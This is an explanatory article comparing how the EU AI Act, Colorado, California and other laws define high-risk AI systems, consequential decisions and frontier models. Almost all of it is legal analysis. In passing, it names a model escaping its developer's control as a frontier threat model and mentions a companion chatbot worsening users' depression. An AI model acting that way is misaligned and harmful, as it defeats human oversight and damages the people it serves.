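# How AI Laws Define High-Risk Systems and Consequential Decisions, and Why It Matters

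## What a scope definition does in an AI law

Most laws on artificial intelligence place duties only on a defined class of systems, uses or companies. The wording that identifies this class is the law's scope definition. The term is "high-risk AI system" in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "consequential decision" in Colorado and "frontier model" in California. A company whose product falls within the definition may have to test and document the product, notify the people it affects and answer to a regulator. If the product falls outside the definition, the company has few or no duties under that law, but older laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety still apply.

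Systems inside the definition face much heavier duties than systems outside it. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet mandatory requirements before they go on the market, while a residual class of minimal-risk systems faces only voluntary codes of conduct (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). Some lighter duties apply more widely; companies must support the AI literacy of their staff whatever the system's risk class. But the expensive duties depend on the definition, so companies have a reason to seek the lower class.

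### Uses and capabilities

One AI product might read job applications and rank the applicants for a recruiter. Another might be a large general-purpose model that can write code, draft letters and hold a conversation.

A use-based definition classifies a system by what people use it for. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It covers the ranking tool, and the tool's sophistication hardly matters, because even a few hundred lines of conventional statistics code can qualify. It does not cover a chatbot built on the general-purpose model, so long as nobody markets or configures the chatbot for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them.

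A capability-based definition depends on how powerful a model is, regardless of how it is used. Legislators cannot measure power directly, so they rely on the amount of computation used to train the model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, above 10^25. The ranking tool falls far below these thresholds, but the general-purpose model may exceed them before it has any customers. If a software firm builds a ranking tool on top of that model, both types of law can apply at once, to different companies and for different reasons.

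Each type of definition is based on a threat model, an account of who gets hurt, how, and how badly. For the ranking tool, the victim is an applicant whom the software marks down because of her age or a database error, and who never learns why. The harm to each person is limited, though it can repeat across thousands of applicants, and a person who knows about it can contest it. Colorado's duties fit this threat model. The employer must give notice that it uses the technology, explain an adverse outcome within thirty days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

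Frontier-model laws address mass harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Notifying the people affected, as a law might require for a rejected applicant, would not help in these cases. The law has to work before the harm happens, so SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

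Laws that define their scope by use are usually meant to prevent unfair treatment, and those that define it by capability are usually meant to prevent catastrophe, but there are exceptions. The EU's high-risk category also includes AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. That definition is based on use, but it is meant to prevent physical injury.

Laws also differ in which companies they bind. A developer (a "provider" in the AI Act) builds a system or puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer or a bank does. In Colorado, a firm can also become a developer by modifying someone else's technology in a way that brings it into the covered class, or by making a component meant for a covered system. An employer that builds a ranking tool purely for its own hiring is a deployer under the Colorado bill, but not a developer.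 Capability-based laws mostly bind developers because the size of the training run triggers these laws, and developers do the training.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers sort legal tests into rules and standards. A rule fixes the test in advance, with a number or a list, while a standard uses words such as "material" or "reasonable" and leaves judgement to whoever applies it. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, and Colorado's "materially influence" is a standard. To meet Colorado's standard, a system's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a score that a recruiter glanced at for ten seconds passes that test.

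A rule lets a company know whether the law applies to it before it spends money, but the rule becomes outdated as technology changes. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that only about a year after the Act entered into force, one group complained that the Commission's proposed amendments had failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic-risk models. A standard can adapt to new technology without a new vote in parliament, but someone has to apply it case by case, often after the harm has occurred.

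Most legislators mix rules with standards, and sometimes they try to turn one into the other. Colorado's attorney general may issue presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" to clarify what "materially influence" means. The EU has tried to clarify "safety component" in a similar way. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it risked covering too many of them. The amended text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lists functions that do not count, including user assistance, performance optimisation and convenience. The next paragraph overrides that list with a standard, under which any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts. The amendment makes easy cases easier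 for providers, but it is doubtful that it helps much with hard ones.

### Where the terms came from

The earliest source of the scope definitions in AI laws is privacy law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Today's AI laws also consider how much a decision matters to the person and how much of it is automated.

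American drafters borrowed the first test. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 and again in later sessions, would have required companies to assess the impact of their automated systems. Its 2022 version applied to "critical decisions", those with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life in fields such as education, work, credit and housing. Congress never passed it, but states kept the combination of a significance test and a list of fields. Colorado's first AI Act, of 2024, covered decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect, which is close to the GDPR's phrase. The 2026 law that replaced it dropped those words. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out that a decision now need only "relate to" a person's access to one of the listed fields, which is a lower threshold, even though the new law is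 narrower in most other ways.

California most clearly keeps the GDPR's test of automation. Its privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and a late change excluded decisions in which a qualified human takes a real part. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that this brought the rules closer to the GDPR's focus on full automation. Australia's Privacy Act takes a different approach. From 10 December 2026, according to Min's *The ADM moment*, organisations covered by the Act must disclose when computer programs make, or "substantially contribute to", decisions that significantly affect people.

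The term "high risk" has a separate origin in risk-based regulation, which *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces to Britain in the 1990s. Policymakers there worried that heavy rules were burdening industry and wanted regulators to focus on the greatest dangers. The approach spread to food safety and finance. European meat inspectors, for example, look for bacteria such as *Salmonella* and examine an animal further when they find signs of risk. The European Commission applied the approach to AI in its April 2021 proposal, which classified as high-risk both AI in already regulated products and AI for a list of sensitive uses.

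Risk regulation did not transfer cleanly to AI, because an inspector can count bacteria but there is no agreed way to measure damage to a fundamental right. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, yet Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating it in the Commission's documents, from the original impact assessment to the recent guidelines. Instead of calculating risk, legislators listed uses of software that they judged in the abstract to be dangerous, including hiring, credit and policing. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, which introduced the EU's capability-based definition.

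### Working through a use-based definition

A company has to answer several questions to determine whether a use-based law covers its product, and the answers for the ranking tool show how those questions are related.

1. Is the use on the list? Employment is one of Colorado's seven "covered domains", and it appears in Annex III of the AI Act, the list of high-risk uses. JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations* quotes California's definition of a "significant decision", which names it too.
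2. Does an exclusion take it off again? Colorado leaves out routine scheduling, for instance, so a tool that only books interviews is out.
3. How much does the system contribute to the decision? Colorado's test is material influence. California's is stricter. In California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, part of the official statement of reasons for the rules, the agency explains that ADMT must replace human decision-making or substantially replace it.
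4. What harm is in view? In Colorado the duty to explain a decision arises only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection. In the EU the concern is a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
5. Who decides? Under the AI Act the provider may itself conclude that its system, though on the Annex III list, poses no significant risk.

How a recruiter uses an automated ranking of applicants can determine whether a law applies to her employer. If she understands what the ranking means, weighs it against the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it, California's duties for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) probably don't apply. Colorado's law probably does, because a ranking that shapes which files she opens first can still affect who gets the job.

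A company's size or type can put its systems outside an AI law before the law's definition of a high-risk system or consequential decision is considered. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, observes that many systems may escape California's rules simply because the underlying privacy statute covers only certain businesses.

### The main laws and their dates

A law's start date is part of its scope, and several start dates have moved. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The new dates cover both the Act's classification rules and the duties that follow from them, so no provider has to classify a hiring tool yet. The California Privacy Protection Agency's ADMT regulations formally took effect in January 2026 but gave businesses another year to meet the duties for significant decisions, according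 to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). As of December 2026, the principal laws and the best-known bills that failed stand as follows.

| Law or bill | Trigger term | Status | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses (Annex III) | High-risk AI system | In force, amended July 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products (Annex I) | High-risk AI system | In force, amended July 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
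| EU AI Act, most capable models | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | In force | 2 August 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decision | Signed May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| California ADMT regulations | Significant decision | Approved September 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AI system built or used for a prohibited purpose | In force | 1 January 2026 |
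| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated employment decision tool | In force | 1 January 2023 (enforcement from 5 July 2023) |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | In force | 22 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | High-risk AI system | Repealed before it took effect | Never |
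| Virginia HB 2094 | High-risk AI system | Vetoed March 2025 | Never |
| California SB 1047 | Covered model | Vetoed September 2024 | Never |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | High-impact system | Lapsed January 2025 | Never |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Critical decision | Lapsed | Never |

Illinois has a frontier-model law as well.

The laws differ in how they treat products that are already in use. Colorado's law applies to every consequential decision from 1 January 2027 onwards, regardless of how old the software is. California also requires tools already in use to comply by that date. In the European Union, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that starts selling a ranking tool in Europe in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore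 keep it outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

AI systems classified as high-risk are not always subject to the AI Act's own duties. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply. An AI safety component in an industrial press, for example, can still be classified as high-risk, but its requirements will come through the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must supplement that regulation with rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

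## Which uses are listed and which are excluded

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act either because it is in a product whose safety the EU already regulates (Article 6(1)) or because its use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). A system that meets neither test is not high-risk under the Act, regardless of the harm it might do.

The AI Act exempts some systems before either test applies. Article 2, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and AI developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts many systems released under an open-source licence, unless they are high-risk.

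### Regulated products and their safety components

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. The laws in Annex I cover toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, radio equipment and other products, so a manufacturer has to check its own product law first to find out whether Article 6(1) applies.

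The fullest guide to these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission would take comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, no final version seems to have appeared. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

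The draft describes two ways in which AI can be a safety component. The first is that the provider designed it to prevent harm, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts equipment down. The second is that its failure could cause harm. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean discomfort or a higher bill. The provider has considerable control over the first test because it writes the instructions and sales material, but less over the second, which depends on how the product is built and how it can break.

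The July 2026 amendments, which wrote much of this into the Act, treat danger to property inconsistently. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property as well as to people, but the new paragraph that brings dangerous "convenience" functions back into the category mentions only health and safety. On a literal reading, a performance-optimising component is no longer a safety component if its failure could ruin expensive equipment but hurt nobody.

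Despite the requirement of third-party assessment, a toy can be high-risk even if no outside body examines it. Toy manufacturers may in some cases certify their own products if they follow official technical standards, known as harmonised standards. The Commission's draft still treats such a toy as high-risk, on the ground that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not change the risk class. The preamble to the amending regulation, which the European Union adopted in July, confirms that manufacturers keep this choice. Under a new Article 6(1c), assessments that product law requires only because of risks such as radio interference do not count. The Commission expects most smart thermostats, washing machines and televisions to stay outside the high-risk category, mainly because their failure would rarely endanger anyone.

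Cars, trains, aircraft and machinery are in Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act does not apply to them. A lane-keeping assistant may well be a safety component, since a fault could steer the car into traffic, but its detailed requirements have to come from vehicle law.

### Employment as an example of Annex III

Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area covers a few specific uses, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. The European Commission describes the list of uses as exhaustive.

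Employment has two entries. One covers recruitment and selection, "in particular" targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The other covers existing workers, and includes decisions on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The recruitment entry clearly covers a tool that ranks job applicants, software that scores their answers in an online assessment, and a background check that labels some of them "high risk".

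Plenty of personnel software falls outside both entries. In the Commission's examples, a program is not high-risk if it only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, or promotes the company as a good place to work without advertising a particular vacancy. The same job-matching technology could be high-risk in one use and not in another. A system that an employment agency uses to match jobseekers with vacancies is high-risk because it affects whom the agency refers to employers. Similar software is not high-risk when a jobseeker uses it to rank vacancies for herself and nobody else sees the results.

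Other areas have equally fine boundaries. The insurance entry covers only life and health insurance, so it excludes software that prices car insurance. The credit entry covers individuals but not companies, and it excludes systems that detect financial fraud. No entry mentions housing. A landlord's screening tool may be covered if it scores an applicant's creditworthiness, but a tool that uses references to predict which tenants will be noisy probably is not.

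Although the list is exhaustive, the wording of each use is open to interpretation. The Commission treats the activities that follow "in particular" as examples. It also reads "recruitment" as including a recruiter's search of databases for possible candidates before a formal procedure begins. It reads "selection" as covering self-employed people, and therefore considers a platform that ranks tradespeople for consumers to be high-risk.

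A small difference in what software does can change its classification. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications falls under the Article 6(3) derogation, the exception for systems that pose no significant risk. If the software works out the required qualifications itself, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, because those requirements help decide who gets the job.

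### Intended purpose, general-purpose systems and agents

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

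This suits a ranking tool, whose brochure describes its single purpose. A general-purpose assistant can also rank applicants, among many other tasks, and its provider may never have mentioned hiring. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

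The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It points out that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. These companies would have to change their marketing as well as their terms, and DLA Piper thinks the standard may be hard to meet.

The default is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose, so foreseeability alone cannot make a use an intended one. The Commission could reply that a use the provider never excluded is not misuse. That reply is convincing if a company advertises its assistant to personnel departments, but weaker if its documents don't mention them, because intended purpose under Article 3(12) depends on what the provider has specified.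 A provider in the latter position would have a respectable argument before the Court of Justice, though a cautious provider will write the exclusion into all of its documents.

Suppose it does so, and an employer uses the assistant for hiring anyway. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that connects the assistant to its applicant database and writes instructions for ranking people has surely changed the purpose. It is much less clear whether a recruiter who pastes six CVs into a chat window has done so. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and will have to address such cases there.

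AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, are difficult to classify because the parts of the chain may not look high-risk individually. One agent might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with a job description, and another rank the results in the recruiter's inbox. The European Commission would assess them as one system if together they serve a listed use. A module that could claim the derogation by itself loses it when the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. Only functions that are genuinely separable, and that feed nothing into the assessment of an individual case, can still claim it. This stops vendors from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking pieces. It helps less when an employer combines pieces from different companies, because someone still has to identify the provider of the whole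 system.

### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The criteria include how widely the system is used, whether it has already caused harm or significant concern, how easily the outcome can be reversed, and how much the people affected depend on it. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It must review the list every year.

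The Commission can't add a ninth area, but it could plausibly add tenant screening to an existing one, since housing looks like an essential private service. A companion chatbot that worsens its users' depression doesn't obviously fit any area, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass an ordinary amendment to include it. Annex I is even harder to extend, because it covers a new kind of product only when the EU amends a product law or adds another one to the annex.

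### The domains in Colorado and California

Colorado and California list areas of life rather than specific uses of software. Under Colorado's definition, a consequential decision must relate to one of seven "covered domains": education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A decision about price or other terms also counts if the terms are likely to substantially limit the person's access.

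California's regulations cover five domains: financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or independent contracting, and health care. A decision is significant only if it results in the provision or denial of one of these, which is a stricter test than Colorado's "relates to". Earlier drafts also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed them before adopting the rules.

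The approaches of the EU and the two states lead to different results for quite ordinary software.

| Use of the system | EU (Annex III) | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a job | Listed | Covered | Covered |
| Choosing freelancers | Listed | Outside | Covered |
| Targeting job advertisements | Listed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Screening tenants | Not listed as such | Covered | Covered |
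| Deciding on a personal loan | Listed | Covered | Covered |
| Pricing car insurance | Not listed | Domain covered, but most insurers exempt | Outside |
| Deciding on public benefits | Listed | Covered | Outside |
| Predicting reoffending for the police | Listed | Outside | Outside |

The table shows only whether the subject matter is on the list. To be covered, a system used for a listed subject must also contribute enough to the decision, and an exception can still exclude it.

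Colorado's law doesn't cover freelancers because its employment domain requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship. The exclusion of job advertisements is a bigger gap. If software shows a vacancy mostly to men under forty, an older woman who doesn't see it won't apply, so no employer rejects her. The EU put targeted job advertising on its list because it determines who hears about the job. Colorado excludes all advertising, along with marketing, search, content moderation and product recommendations. California excludes advertising too. Discrimination law may still apply to the advertiser, but the older woman gets no notice under either state's rules and has no adverse decision to contest.

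### Colorado's exclusions

Colorado's bill sets out exclusions in more than one place. Its definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out fourteen named technologies, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spam filters and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are on the list only if they require human analysis and contain no machine learning. California has a similar list, but it excludes a technology only if it does not replace human decision-making. Colorado's bill has no such general condition, so a vendor could try to describe a scoring product as a "database". That argument should fail, because a database that produces scores does more than store data, but the text does not quite rule it out.

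The next exclusion covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The definition of a consequential decision contains a second exclusion for summaries, which applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Language models can summarise a ten-page application in a paragraph, and a summary that omits the applicant's best qualification may hurt her chances as much as a low score. An employer relying on the second exclusion would have to ask whether the summary contains such an inference, but it might avoid that question by relying on the first, depending on what "administrative processing" means. The attorney general can clarify the bill by rule and would do well to settle this.

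The exclusions also cover fraud prevention, including identity verification, as well as cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering controls and compliance with economic sanctions. Legislators have a good reason for this, since a bank that explains its fraud checks to every customer also explains them to fraudsters. But a person denied a bank account because software wrongly flagged her as a fraud risk is in the same position as one who fails a credit check. The EU's exception is narrower in form because it applies only to the creditworthiness entry.

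Further exclusions depend on who uses the system. Insurers that fall under Colorado's existing statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as compliant with the new law in their insurance business. Most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, including most hospitals and health insurers. These organisations must still tell patients in general terms that they use advanced technologies, disclose more when software determines eligibility for financial assistance, and follow the ordinary rules when they hire staff. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are fully exempt. These provisions remove a large part of insurance and health care, two of the seven covered domains, so comparing Colorado with California by the number of domains overstates the difference.

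### Can a supplier leave the law by writing a policy?

Colorado's law excludes a chatbot only if an acceptable use policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and no one has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for that purpose.

A policy alone is therefore not enough. A supplier fails the second condition if its policy forbids hiring decisions but it sells a "recruitment assistant". The condition also refers to "a person", not to the supplier. If an employer sets up a chatbot to choose between applicants, the employer has configured it for a consequential decision, and on the natural reading the exclusion no longer protects that use. The employer becomes a deployer with duties to notify and explain, regardless of the supplier's policy.

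The supplier faces much less legal risk. Developers owe documentation to their customers only where somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence such decisions. A supplier that never promotes its chatbot for hiring may therefore have no duties, even without a policy forbidding that use. If it does have a policy, the bill does not require it to check whether customers obey. Learning that a customer is breaking the policy does not trigger the developer's duties either, because knowledge triggers them only when the use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses", and a forbidden use is not. A supplier that knows about widespread breaches and keeps selling to the same customers might eventually appear to have intended them, but an enforcer would have to prove that intent.

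A supplier can fall outside Colorado's law, but mostly through what it sells and how it sells it. The policy gives the supplier some extra protection, while the customer still has the duties. This is close to the reverse of the Commission's default for general-purpose systems. A provider that markets a broad assistant without excluding any uses may have a high-risk system in the EU, but will probably have no duties in Colorado if it doesn't mention consequential decisions.

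The exclusion has another weakness. A bank might have a website chatbot that answers questions about mortgages but is neither intended nor allowed, under the bank's policy, to decide on loans. If a customer asks about her chances, receives a discouraging answer and never applies, the chatbot has affected her access to credit, but the bank can say that it made no decision about her.

### Size thresholds in California

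California's size limits come from its privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. A for-profit company that does business in the state qualifies if it has annual gross revenue above $26,625,000, earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. The state adjusts the $26,625,000 figure for inflation every two years.

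A firm with forty employees and $10 million in revenue that does not trade in personal data could let software choose its staff with no human involvement and have no duties under these rules. The rules also exclude public universities and government agencies of any size, because they are not businesses. Colorado's bill has no revenue threshold. It defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which covers the small firm but does not clearly describe a state benefits office, even though public benefits are one of the seven domains.

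### South Korea, Brazil, Vietnam and Canada

Article 2 of South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI as a system that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten listed areas. These are energy supply, drinking water, health care provision, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, judgements with a significant effect on individual rights such as hiring and loan screening, transport, public-sector decisions that affect citizens, and the evaluation of school pupils. The government can add other areas by presidential decree.

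The Korean list looks shorter than Annex III, but it could cover some uses that Annex III doesn't clearly cover, such as tenant screening. This is because it includes individual judgements with significant effects and gives hiring and loans only as examples. A system in a named area is high-impact only if its potential effect is significant. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies may ask the science ministry to confirm.

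The version of Brazil's bill 2338/2023 that the Senate passed in December 2024 is closer to the European model. It lists uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, justice, policing and migration. It also names autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU mostly covers through its product laws. Regulators could add uses based on criteria such as the scale and reversibility of the harm, and would not be limited to a fixed set of areas. An earlier version listed large-scale content recommendation by internet platforms, but senators removed that entry shortly before the vote.

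Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, a system is high-risk if it could cause significant damage to life, health, the lawful rights of people and organisations, the public interest or national security. Classification depends on factors such as the system's effect on rights and safety, its field of use and the number of people it could affect. The Prime Minister is responsible for issuing the detailed list of high-risk systems. The executive can therefore change the law's practical scope without a change to the statute, so companies have to watch for decrees.

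Canada tried an open definition and retreated from it. When the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, the bill defined a high-impact system only as one that met criteria in future regulations. Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it would cover. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of use:

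- employment decisions
- decisions on whether to provide a service to someone, and at what price
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- law enforcement

The bill lapsed before Parliament could adopt them. The content-ranking class covers uses that Brazil's senators removed and Colorado expressly excludes. Annex III does not mention content ranking either, and the EU regulates large platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Content-ranking systems influence what a very large number of people read each day, so the size of the risk alone does not easily explain these choices. Legislators were also deciding which industries they were willing to regulate, and through which statute.

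### Closed lists and open criteria

A closed list lets most companies find out quickly that a law does not apply to them. Unless it sells the app to asylum offices or courts, the maker of a translation app can read Annex III and conclude that it is not covered. An open test of "significant damage" gives the same company no clear answer. It may pay a lawyer to learn that the law probably does not apply, and a small company may not be able to afford one. Canada's experience suggests that an open test also weakens political support, since even people who favour regulation find it hard to back a law whose scope nobody can state.

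Closed lists can be less predictable than they seem. The Commission's draft on Annex III runs to more than 140 pages, and much of it concerns the boundaries of the listed uses. Companies whose products are near a boundary have to read those pages almost as carefully as they would an open standard. The predictability mainly helps companies whose products are nowhere near the list, which are probably the majority.

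Lists of regulated uses become outdated. The first version of Annex III dates from 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were in common use, and the July 2026 amendments left its eight areas unchanged. Colorado's list is harder to update than the EU's because the attorney general can clarify existing terms but cannot add a domain. South Korea's decree power and Brazil's proposed criteria would allow a quicker response to an unforeseen use, but would also give officials more discretion over which companies carry the regulatory burden.

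A list that officials can extend within published criteria seems better than either extreme, but this depends on whether they can apply the criteria in practice. Article 7 requires the Commission to compare the risk of a new use with that of existing uses, which is hard without an agreed way to measure risk. The Commission must also consider harm that has already occurred, so the evidence for adding a use will often come from people the system has harmed.

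## How much the system must contribute to the decision

A system that someone uses for a listed purpose can still fall outside a law if it contributes too little to the decision. The main tests of contribution, from narrowest to broadest, are:

- GDPR, Article 22: a decision "based solely on automated processing"
- California's regulations: technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making
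- Colorado's 2026 law: technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision
- Colorado's 2024 law, now repealed: a system that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision

Colorado's 2024 law defined "substantial factor" so loosely that the test covered more than the state's "material influence" test, even though a substantial factor sounds weightier.

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants and room for 20 interviews. With a cut-off, a tool scores everyone, a recruiter considers the 20 highest scorers, and nobody reads the other 180 files. In a side-by-side review, the recruiter reads all 200 files with the score next to each. With summaries only, the tool condenses each file into a paragraph without scoring it, and the recruiter chooses. The laws treat these arrangements differently, although the same applicants could get interviews under all three.

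### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR covers the 180 applicants whose applications no person read. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contract or consent must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

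In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an employer avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm" 180 times. Under the guidelines, a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and doesn't just routinely apply the machine's result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023 in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

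The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

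The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. Most persuasively, it reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision. The lender could not give a proper one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

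After this judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how far the person who signs the decision relies on the score, so a human signature at the end of the process no longer settles the question. The Court did not state how strong the reliance must be, though a score that leads to refusal in almost every case is clearly enough. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an employer that runs the tool itself. Such an employer can explain its own score, so the gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision is absent. Article 22 would probably still cover a recruiter who simply invites the highest scorers, but because of the older guidelines on token review rather than this judgment.

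SCHUFA suggests that a vendor that scores applicants may be the one making the automated decision. The Colorado Department of Law raises the same problem in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), asking who should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs a tool and an employer relies on its output. One option is to make deployers responsible for all of these duties even when a vendor operates the technology. The applicant would then have one clear place to complain, but the employer would need the vendor's cooperation to answer her.

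### California's "substantially replace"

California's test is close to the GDPR's, but the regulations define human involvement in much more detail. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a human reviewer counts only if she meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret and use the output.
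2. She reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who reads only the scores fails the second condition, and one who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking fails the third. Both conditions must be met for the decision in question, so the same tool can be in scope for some applicants and out of scope for others. If the employer uses a cut-off, no human is involved in rejecting the 180 applicants below it, but there may be enough human involvement in choosing among the other 20.

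An earlier draft, which the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed in late 2024, would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by serving as a key factor in it. A score that a recruiter weighs seriously in a side-by-side review could easily have met that description. The agency dropped this category in 2025, so the rule no longer depends on how much the output matters to a qualified reviewer.

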